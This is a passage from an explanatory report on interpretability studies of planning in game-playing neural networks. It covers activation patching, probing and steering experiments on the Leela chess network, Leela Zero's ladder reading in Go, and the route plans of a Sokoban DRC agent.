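Jenner replied that the winning chances were low probably because the problems are too hard. He argued that the network often doesn't understand the position and gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural. His team had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the much weaker network could solve. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected critics to object that it selects puzzles that are hard for transformers.

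Jenner also predicted that, on p.b.'s problems, the weak network would give the right first move a noticeable probability, the Leela network would be less confident than on his team's puzzles, and the patching experiments would show smaller effects. He offered to test these predictions. He also expected the Leela network to get later moves wrong fairly often after a correct first move. p.b. counted a problem as solved if the first move was right, so the results do not show how often the network could have completed the mate.

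The policy and value outputs can also disagree when the network isn't guessing, because they learned from different data. The policy output learned from the moves that a search preferred. The value output learned from the results of games, and a player who is a queen down nearly always loses. A network could therefore find a promising line and still give a low estimate because of the missing queen. On the filtered puzzles, disrupting L12H12 lowers the value output, so that output does depend on look-ahead. The low estimates are good evidence that the network rarely calculates the whole mate in compositions, but weaker evidence about the tactical puzzles.

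p.b. accepted that the results also fit a mixture in which patterns do most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps. But p.b. considered it ruled out that deliberate calculation provides a substantial part of the network's skill at puzzles. Jenner thought this went too far, since p.b. had also examined an unusual kind of position. He nevertheless found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Much of that strength, he noted elsewhere, comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game.

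Whatever the network computes internally, it performs much worse alone than with even a brief external search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested a Leela network with and without MCTS. The policy output alone solved 88.6% of their puzzles and had a tournament rating of 2292. With 400 simulations per move, the engine solved 99.6% and its rating rose to 2858.

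p.b. proposed another test that comes close to redirecting, which is to fine-tune the network on helpmates. In a helpmate, both players cooperate to checkmate one of the kings, so the rules stay the same but one player's objective is reversed. A general look-ahead algorithm should adapt quickly, while patterns for beating an unwilling opponent would be of little use. Jenner expected fine-tuning to be faster than training from scratch, but mostly because of knowledge closer to patterns than to search. Since fine-tuning can change every weight, a success could also come from new machinery.

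### A placebo for patching

Another criticism concerns the causal methods. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined how a different chess network represents absolute pins. An absolutely pinned piece shields its own king from an enemy rook, bishop or queen, so it cannot legally leave the line between them.

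The network is a transformer with 270 million parameters, the largest that Ruoss and colleagues trained. Given a position and a possible move, it predicts Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move. It does this by assigning a probability to each of 128 equal buckets between 0% and 100%. To play, it evaluates every legal move and chooses the one with the highest expected value.

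A linear probe detected pins in this network's activations much better than probes trained on the raw board, on an untrained network or with random labels. The researchers then took the average difference between activations with and without a pin, and patched activations along that direction. This changed the predicted values, which would normally count as evidence that the network uses its representation of pins.

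Two controls weakened this interpretation. The first was a placebo, a direction for the broader concept of a king in line with a rook, bishop or queen, whether or not there is a pin. A change of the same size along the placebo direction had a larger effect, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The second control showed that the network's chosen move rarely changed, even though the predicted values often moved to a different bucket.

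Each bucket is less than one percentage point wide, so a small change can move a value into another. Suppose three moves have predicted values of 62%, 55% and 48%, and patching lowers them all by five points. Every value changes bucket, but the network still plays the first move.

The placebo was not inert, since a rook facing a king often affects who is winning, so the network may still respond to pins. The result does show that a change in output after patching doesn't identify the concept responsible, and that a comparison with random directions can fail to reveal this.

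The Leela experiments already had counterparts to several of these controls:

| Control | In the Leela experiments |
|---|---|
| A probe on an untrained network | Yes: the probe did far worse there |
| An effect on moves as well as values | Yes: the main results measure the log-odds of the right move |
| Similar interventions elsewhere | Yes: other squares, other attention weights and random squares |
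| A placebo for a related concept | In part: heads for other types of piece, on the same square |

Jenner and colleagues compared the landing square with whichever other square had the largest effect, so the comparison covers any other tempting square for the rook. That makes it unlikely that the landing square matters only because it is generally important. But the vector for h4 could contain the plan "rook to h4 next", or only the fact that a rook there would attack the king, which p.b.'s patterns also depend on. To separate these, researchers would need to change one without changing the other, which the Leela probe did not make possible.

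Testing pawn forks as well as knight forks changed the interpretation of the Maia-3 head that suppresses aimless knight moves. Removing the head lowered the scores of 100 knight forks by 2.78 on average, while removing any other head in the same layer changed them by at most 0.14, so the head looked like a fork detector. Then *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* (2026) repeated the test on 250 pawn forks, and their scores rose by only 0.10 on average.

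Further tests suggested that the head adjusts the scores of knight moves according to how good they are. Without it, the scores of bad knight moves that attack nothing rose by 0.78, and those of good attacking moves fell by 0.67. This supports the view that the network relies on shortcuts tuned to good play. The sizes of these effects call for some caution, because the study counted a move as good if it was the network's own first choice, and the head helps determine that choice.

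### Reading ladders in Go

In Go, some judgements that seem to require reading far ahead do not. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker threatens to capture at every turn and the defender can only extend the threatened group, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. When they reach the edge, the attacker captures the group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a "ladder breaker", already lies on the path, the group escapes.

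Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how Leela Zero assesses ladders. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero whose network has 40 layers with 256 channels each. As in Leela Chess Zero, the policy output was trained to match the results of a search. Du made 50 pairs of positions, with a breaker in one position of each pair, and ran the network without search. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

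Du then patched activations from the positions with breakers into those without. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full difference in log-probability, enough to lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7% of the difference.

The judgement also forms too early for the network to have played out a long ladder. Information in this network can spread by at most two points per layer in each direction. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the start of the ladder, and channel 118 responds about as soon as that is possible. Some other channels seemed to play out the ladder, but Du found that they did not affect the decision. Du concluded that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics rather than internal search.

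A simple ladder follows a fixed diagonal, so the network only has to check that path for stones. Chess combinations rarely follow such a predictable path, and the Leela chess network can pass information across the whole board in a single layer. Du's result therefore doesn't explain the chess findings, but it shows that a network can learn from a search and correctly predict the outcome of a long forced line without working through the moves.

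Channel 118 also suggests that even a network made of shortcuts can keep some knowledge separate from its preferences. When Du moved a stone so that the ladder no longer existed, the policy output changed completely, but the channel stayed almost the same. The channel seems to record a fact about the stones, with other components determining whether that fact affects the move. A player who wanted to lose the group could use the same fact. Someone would still have to build the part that plans with this knowledge.

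### Unusual positions and changed rules

If a network has learned general rules and a general planner, it should cope with positions that never occur in its training data. Tests of this have used networks other than Leela's. An earlier project, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), tried many changes to the rules of chess but trained a new network from scratch for each, so it did not test whether a trained network's planning carries over to new rules.

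Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's choice of move. They removed every training position with a set of pieces that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones, without blocking illegal moves:

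| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

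The network's knowledge of how pieces move held up much better than its choice among the legal moves. Some of the gap comes from the measure, because a starting position has several equally good moves and the network may prefer a different one from Stockfish. Still, the small drop on unfamiliar puzzles shows that its tactical skill does not depend on having seen the same set of pieces before.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reached a more negative conclusion about the network from Ruoss and colleagues. They trained probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, on standard chess and applied them to 240 positions from Chess960 games. With their best method, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, which they attribute to memorized patterns. But probes trained on Chess960 positions also did poorly,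 so the new positions may be harder to classify, or there may be too few of them to train on. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found a similar weakness in the play of language models, which was decent in familiar kinds of position and brittle elsewhere.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Horde, a variant with a different objective. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network made legal moves about 96% of the time but played badly. It rated 127 points below the weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish, which searches using the variant's rules, whereas in standard chess it rated 341 points above the weakest version of Stockfish in the tournament. It won 31 of 250 games as White and, according to the table of results, 45 of 250 as Black, the side with the new objective. The text gives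 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colours.

This is a weaker test of redirecting than it appears, because the network receives only the position, which does not indicate that Black's objective has changed. Mészáros and colleagues observed that the network treats captures as good, but captures are usually good in ordinary chess too, so its old preferences could have produced those wins. Its many losses are also weak evidence against a separable planner, because such a planner would not have received the new objective.

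## Chess positions where the network finds the right move and then drops it

If look-ahead and preference are partly separate in the Leela network, they should sometimes conflict. The network could work out a winning line but output another move because a general preference outweighs the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, reported that the network often finds a puzzle's solution in its middle layers and then discards it. They first presented this as a sign that the network does not refine its answer smoothly. In the revised paper, from late 2026, they attribute the discarded solutions to a learned preference for safe play and recover most of them by steering.

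### Reading a move choice from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues get move probabilities from every layer by adapting the logit lens. This method comes from research on language models and passes a middle layer's activations to the output. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

Each layer has an attention step, followed by a feed-forward step that processes each square separately. Both update a square's vector *h* in the same way:

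h ← Norm(2.34 h + f(h))

Here *f* is what the step computes, and Norm centres and rescales the result. To read layer 10, the researchers run layers 0 to 10 normally and set f(h) to zero in every later step. The remaining layers then only rescale the vectors, and the policy output turns them into move probabilities. Some other versions of the lens train a translator for each layer to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide disagreements between that layer and the final output.

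The intermediate policies play recognizable chess. In a tournament between them, layer 0 rated 609, layer 10 rated 1082, layer 13 rated 1670 and the full network 2268. In the middle layers, the ranking of moves barely correlates with the final ranking, although the probabilities are about as concentrated as they are at the end. The network seems to reorder its candidate moves late rather than gradually concentrating probability on one.

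These readings need some caution. The policy output was trained to interpret only the last layer, so it may decode information in a middle layer poorly. And even when the right move tops a middle layer's list, the network may not have worked it out.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right move leads at some middle layer but not in the final output. In their main example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, but the network retreats the queen to c8 and stays in a lost position. The probabilities of some of Black's moves change as follows:

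| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | 45.7% | 66.5% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen takes g3 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

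The right move already leads at layer 0, but probably not because of look-ahead. The black queen's four possible captures together have 98% of the probability at that layer, so the network apparently just favours captures. At layer 12, however, the winning capture rises to 88%, while the other three fall to about 6% combined.

To collect more cases, the researchers filtered Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had done, then selected the forgotten ones. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, to make sure it could play the continuation. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that pass the filter and that the network solves. The same forgetting occurs in four other Leela networks they checked.

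In this set, "solved at a middle layer" means only that the right first move was the network's top choice at one or more layers. A bias toward captures could explain some of the cases where this happens early, since 77.9% of the right moves are captures. The cases where it happens late are stronger evidence. The right move is still the top choice at layer 13 in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and after the attention step of layer 14 in 63.4%.

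### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main tests from the original look-ahead study on these puzzles. The first was activation patching, which they could apply to 5,597 of them. As in solved puzzles, patching the landing square of the 3rd move had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and this effect shrank after layer 11 as the information moved to the landing square of the 1st move. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the right move starts with a lower probability, which limits how far patching can reduce it. By their criterion, which compares the 3rd move's landing square with random squares, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles.

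Probes for the 3rd move reached up to 79% accuracy on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so at least part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves rather than from weaker look-ahead.

The third test cut L12H12's link from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square. This lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, similar to the result in the original study. In the example above, the probability of the queen capture fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

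These results show that the network represents the winning line and that this representation supports whatever probability the right move has left. They don't show that look-ahead put the right move in the lead. To test that, the researchers took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move led at layer 13, cut various links, and checked whether the move still led at that layer. One of these links was in L13H3, another head from *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

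| Links cut | Right move loses its lead at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| 3rd move to 1st move in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other links in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other link in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| 3rd move to 1st move in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other link in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

So in roughly 900 puzzles, the right move led only while these two links were intact. Sandmann and colleagues treat the percentages as lower bounds, since the information can also take other routes. In the remaining puzzles, the right move may have led because the network looked ahead through those routes, or because the move looked attractive even without look-ahead. The dispute over whether such effects reflect look-ahead or learned patterns also applies to these tests.

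### What displaces the right move

In 87.3% of the filtered puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, which Sandmann and colleagues define as a line in which the player's material at some point falls below its starting level. The right first move gives check in 76.9% of the puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The 87.3% figure overstates the contrast with solved puzzles because the filter favours sacrifices. In a fairer comparison, using 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

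In positions where the right move still leads after the last attention step, only the last feed-forward step can displace it. That step processes each square separately, so it can't follow the line of play any further and can use only the information that earlier layers have brought to the square. This is what we would expect if a general preference overrode a result that look-ahead had already produced.

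Whatever prevents some sacrifices in the last layer also contributes to good moves in other positions, so the layer can't be treated as a detachable module for caution. The full network rates about 600 points higher than the policy read from layer 13. The last layer raises the right move's median probability from 47% to 80% on solved puzzles and lowers it from 26% to 16% on forgotten ones.

To measure the preference for safety, the researchers used the handwritten evaluation of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. It scores concepts such as king safety and threats separately, in hundredths of a pawn. For a concept *c*, they calculated how much each legal move *m* changes its score, Δc(m), and averaged the changes using the probabilities π from a given layer:

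preference for c = Σ π(m) Δc(m)

If a layer assigns 70% probability to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 and 30% to one that worsens it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favour moves that make threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11, the network increasingly favours moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Its play also improves most in these layers, so on ordinary positions the shift toward safety may just be part of playing better. Lin and colleagues saw similar overcaution when BT4 gave a mate in one too low a probability.

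### Why the lost solutions count as mistakes

The policy output learned to copy a search, so the search might have favored the quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the self-play search from training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

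The preference for safety therefore looks like a heuristic that works in most training positions but that the network also applies where it is wrong. It is not part of the objective, and training on the objective would correct it. This matters for separation because it shows that a network can acquire a preference that affects its moves but differs from what its training rewards in a particular position. It doesn't show that the network represents winning as an objective and caution as something else.

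The same search also corrects most of these mistakes when people use the Leela engine. The engine plays the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it can search eight positions, and in 99.1% when it can search 2,048. Taking its move probabilities from layer 13 instead of layer 14 raises the eight-position figure to 75.3%. On puzzles the network normally solves, however, the policy from layer 13 alone is right only 76.7% of the time.

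### What the value output shows

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output rates the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. This comparison requires running the network again on each resulting position. After the right move, the sacrifice is already on the board, which leaves one less move to predict. The higher rating therefore doesn't show that the network had identified the winning move when it chose another.

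In the puzzle position, the value output doesn't reflect the win. It gives an average winning chance of 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. After the right move is played in forgotten puzzles, the average rises to 75.6%. In the example with the queen, the estimate rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimates with a version of the Bellman equation in which the player follows the network's own policy instead of the best one:

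V(s) = Σ π(m) V(position after m)

On forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the network's direct output of 21.6%. The value output seems to estimate the network's chance of winning if it plays cautiously, choosing moves with its usual probabilities and making its usual mistakes.

This agreement counts against a clean separation between a planner that finds lines and an evaluation that scores them. An evaluation based on the best line found by look-ahead should predict a likely win before the move is played. But the value output was computed from the last layer, after the right move had lost its lead, so an earlier layer might have represented the win. Computing the value output from layer 12, as the researchers did with the policy output, could test this.

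### Steering against caution

If a preference for safety displaces the right moves, then weakening it should restore them. For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how small changes in the activations would alter the final policy's preference for the concept. They averaged the answers over all 64 squares of 10,000 ordinary game positions. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v* of 768 numbers. They then changed every square's vector by

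h′ = h + α L v

where *L* is the average length of the vectors at that layer and α sets the strength and sign. No puzzles went into the calculation of *v*, though the researchers used puzzles to choose α.

The best setting made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It shifted each output vector of layer 13 by half the average length (α = −0.5), a large change. To avoid tuning and testing on the same puzzles, the researchers repeatedly chose the strength on a random half of the 10,000 general puzzles and measured the result on the other half. On average, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

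Across all 10,000 puzzles, this setting made the network solve 519 it had missed and miss 129 it had solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the filtered forgotten puzzles, after the researchers removed the few that appeared in both sets. Steering toward the network's own threats or a more exposed enemy king worked nearly as well. Making the network give less weight to its own king's safety helped less, and only in the last layers.

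As a control, the researchers tried 50 random directions and chose the best strength for each in the same way. On average these did much worse, so the gain does not come from disturbing the last layers arbitrarily. It is harder to tell whether the steering reduces caution or just promotes certain types of moves. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the right first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a crude bias toward such moves would also solve many of them.

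Sandmann and colleagues tested whether a bias toward sharp moves explains the recovery of forgotten puzzles by measuring how well each concept distinguishes sharp moves from the other candidates. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But the two concepts for threats and the one for the enemy king's exposure recovered more than this relationship predicts, so the bias probably explains some but not all of the effect.

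### Whether steering brings out computed solutions

Whether the recovered moves come from look-ahead matters for the argument about separation. Sandmann and colleagues did not report any patching, ablation or probing of the steered network. In the best setting, the steering acts after layer 13, downstream of L12H12 and L13H3, so it can't have changed what they computed. It could still have promoted the right move for a reason unrelated to that computation.

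Steering the network on the forgotten puzzles while also cutting the links from the 3rd move to the 1st in L12H12 and L13H3 would settle this. If the recovered moves disappeared much more often than after cutting other links, the steering would be bringing out results of look-ahead. If they remained, the network would mostly be choosing them because they look aggressive.

With steering at layer 2, the network solved 92.1% of the general puzzles. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, the researchers tracked the right move's probability through the later layers. It stayed close to its unsteered value through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds arose in the last layer. Early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the late override. This gives their account some indirect support, but move probabilities don't show whether the network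 reached them in the same way.

Some of the gain is harder to explain as the recovery of lost solutions. In the general set, the best setting solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those whose solution had not appeared at any layer. These percentages imply that, of the 519 newly solved puzzles, about 280 were forgotten ones and about 240, nearly half, were puzzles where the lens had found no solution.

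That doesn't rule out look-ahead in those puzzles, because a move found by look-ahead could have ranked second at every layer. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) found that the right move was BT4's second choice in 71% of its failures. After they trained the network further through self-play, it solved some of these near misses, but none where the right move had started with a probability below roughly 5%. A small push in favour of sharp moves could turn near misses into solutions whether look-ahead or a simpler heuristic had made the move a close second.

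Positions in which a tempting sacrifice fails would help to show whether the network still uses its look-ahead, because a network that did should reject the bad sacrifices even with less caution. The 129 lost puzzles are only about 1.5% of those it had solved before, so it evidently didn't start sacrificing at random. But puzzles usually reward sharp play, which makes them a lenient test.

Sandmann and colleagues also tested the steered network only on puzzles, and steering may weaken its play in full games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost about 260 Elo points.

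### Caution and the objective

The steering results suggest that what the Leela network computes is partly independent of how it chooses moves. A change computed from ordinary positions and applied just before the last layer altered thousands of choices, and look-ahead had supported many of the newly chosen moves. Such a late change would probably not have worked this well if every calculation of a line had been inseparable from a preference for safe moves.

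However, this is only half of a test for selective change. An intervention after layer 13 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so we can learn little from it about whether preferences also shape look-ahead in those layers. The successful steering at layer 2 is more relevant, but the researchers would need to repeat the look-ahead tests under that steering to show that the network's predictions stayed accurate.

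Both preferences also concern how to win. A cautious player and an aggressive one have the same objective, and the steering counted as a success because the network found more winning moves. Stockfish's concepts describe the board directly after a move, so the researchers changed how much the network favours certain immediate effects, but not the final outcome it plans for.

Such a change can fall far short of giving an agent a new objective. Adding 0.2 to the value-table agent's estimate for every step to the right in the corridor would make it step right from square 2, but it would still turn back at square 3. It would have a new preference for stepping right but no ability to plan a route to square 4.

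The steering method could use a quantity that conflicts with winning, such as the chance of losing after each move, because it needs only a number for each move. Someone could then test the steered network on positions where a player can force the opponent to give checkmate, but only by a sequence of several moves. Finding those sequences would be evidence that the network's look-ahead can serve a different objective, whereas giving away a queen at the first opportunity would show only a changed preference.

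## Probing and steering plans in Sokoban agents

In the chess experiments, steering changed which moves the Leela network favours. In Sokoban, researchers can read and change something closer to a whole plan, because positions in the DRC's memory correspond to squares on the board, and a planned route appears there as a chain of squares. These experiments give strong evidence that the network plans, but they change its routes without changing its objective.

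### Performance and thinking time

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) on 900,000 levels, and it then solved 99% of new levels of the same kind. A large network without memory solved 96%. I2A, an earlier agent that learns a model of the game and simulates moves with it, solved 84%.

The DRC generalized to new levels rather than just memorizing the ones it trained on. When DRC(3,3) trained on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. DRC(3,3) also lost only about 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes instead of four.

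Guez and colleagues then forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, so that it kept computing on an unchanged board. They used medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts. The extra steps raised the solve rate by about 5%, while a recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory gained nothing.

Extra time would help any process that improves its answer step by step, including one that applies the same heuristics repeatedly. To find out what the DRC does with the time, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* used probes that predict which way a box will next leave each square. The probes, which read all three layers and were trained on hard levels, predicted over 90% of box moves correctly 50 steps in advance. For comparison, the median solution to a standard training level takes 30 steps.

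The plan that these probes decode becomes longer and more accurate during extra thinking steps. Six extra steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. In the levels that the network solved only with extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The extra steps seem to help mostly by preventing an early push that blocks the other boxes.

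### Pacing in cycles

The trained DRC sometimes gains thinking time on its own by walking in a loop and returning to its starting square without touching a box. Each step lowers its score and delays later rewards, but *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* argues that training reinforces the loops because a more complete plan prevents errors that the network can't undo.

The researchers recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared steps in cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes. They measured the plan's accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the moves that will happen and predicts few that won't.

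| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the plan at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

Plans improve faster during cycles, but they also start out worse and so have more room to improve. The interventions are stronger evidence that the network needs the extra time a cycle provides rather than the movement itself. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also stopped the network just before a cycle and made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed, for at least 30 steps, the path it would have taken after the cycle.

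To test the role of the reward, they trained new networks that could also choose to stand still. Moving always carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for standing still ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. The networks stood still more often when the penalty for it was smaller, but the total number of steps spent standing still or walking in cycles stayed roughly constant. Standing still therefore replaced much of the pacing, as we would expect if the pacing served to gain time. Some of the remaining cycles may be accidental.

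A probe for whether the agent was currently in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The network may therefore have no separate signal to keep waiting until its plan is ready. Perhaps the agent paces because an unfinished plan doesn't favour any direction strongly enough to send it toward a box.

### Planning without the value output

The DRC's output layers accept only boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall, but its recurrent layers can process a board of any size. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes a version without the output layers, which chooses each move by combining the predictions of next-move probes from all over the board. This version solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area of its training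 levels, and one required 128 thinking steps. In a series of zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on anything larger, however long it was given to think.

They removed the value output, among other parts, so any evaluation that shapes the plan must happen in the recurrent layers. In the Leela network, too, such evaluation must happen outside the value output.

The value output may even be a summary of the plan. A probe on the network's activations, averaged over the board, explained at least 95% of the variance in the value output. The researchers think such a probe mainly counts the squares that the agent is going to step on. Every step carries the same penalty, so this count almost determines the reward still to come.

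They also looked for separate values attached to competing plans and found none. The number of thinking steps a level required was not clearly related to the number of positions A* had to expand. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. If so, there may be no final comparison between plans that someone could reverse to redirect the network.

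### Two facts about each square

Bush and colleagues began with a hypothesis about the form of the plan. In Sokoban, what happens to a square depends on the squares next to it, so they expected the network to plan with facts about individual squares. They chose two:

- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- Box push direction is the direction in which the next box to leave the square will move.

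Either fact can also take the value "never". Both depend on the agent's future moves, so the researchers could label the squares only after the agent had finished each level. The correct labels also change during play. For example, a square's box push direction becomes "never" after the last box leaves that square.

Most squares in a level remain unused, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five answers and averaged them. Their scores for the second layer give these averages:

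| | Network, one square | Raw board, one square | Network, 3 × 3 squares | Raw board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The smallest probes, called 1x1 probes, use only the DRC's activations at the square in question. They do far better than probes on the raw board, so the DRC must have computed most of this information. Adding the neighbouring squares helps probes on the raw board a great deal but hardly helps probes on the DRC, so the DRC evidently stores each fact at the square it concerns.

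Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next moves. They trained much larger probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan seems to be a map of routes that doesn't specify the order in which the agent will follow them.

### How the map fills in

In handmade levels, Bush and colleagues read the map after each tick (one run of the network's three layers). Some routes grew forward from a box, while others grew backward from a target until they reached a box or met a route coming the other way. Several routes could grow during the same tick. Growing routes from both ends resembles bidirectional search, which saves work because the two halves can meet in the middle.

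The network also revised its routes. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This would have blocked the agent's way to another box and target, and within a few ticks the network switched to a longer route. In another level, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target. Only one of them could reach a different target, and the network rerouted that box.

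Bush and colleagues interpret these revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. But a rule that weakens conflicting routes could produce the same revisions without comparing how good their results would be. The network also doesn't resolve every conflict. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes a level where the DRC tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

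For a broader test, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. On average, the plan's accuracy rose over those ticks in every layer.

They also built levels with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. If the agent starts by pushing the first box onto the nearby target, it can no longer enter the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without extra thinking steps, but it needed three to do the same when the corridor was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the network has to extend a route back from the far end before it can detect the conflict at the entrance.

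The plans and the benefit from extra time also appear together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many additional medium levels, out of 1,000, the network solved when given five thinking steps. The probes' accuracy correlated strongly with the number of additional levels solved. Many abilities improve early in training, though, so this is weaker evidence than changing the plan and observing what the agent does.

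### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To make the network represent a particular answer at a square, Bush and colleagues add the probe's vector of weights for that answer, *w*, to the memory *g* at the square:

g′ = g + w

They tried this first in levels where the agent can take either a short or a long path to the area with the boxes and targets. Left alone, it takes the short one. The intervention works as follows:

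1. At every square on the short path, the researchers add the vector for "never" from the probe for agent approach direction. They repeat this at every step of the episode.
2. At the first square of the long path, they add the vector for the direction that leads the agent onto it. They stop once the agent has stepped there.
3. The agent plays the rest of the level. The intervention counts as a success only if the agent solves the level by the long path.

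In the second type of level, three boxes start beside targets, and the fourth can reach its target by a short or a long route. The researchers make the same kind of edit with vectors for box push direction, adding the directional vector at the fourth box's starting square.

They designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to get 200. They edited one layer at a time and repeated the experiment with five independently trained probes. As a control, they used vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar length. The average success rates were:

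| Layer edited | Agent route, trained probes | Agent route, random probes | Box route, trained probes | Box route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often in most of these tests, and their success varied widely from one set to another. The agent had only two routes available, so almost any disturbance of the short one may sometimes send it down the other. The result for box routes at layer 3 is the most persuasive, because random vectors almost never worked there.

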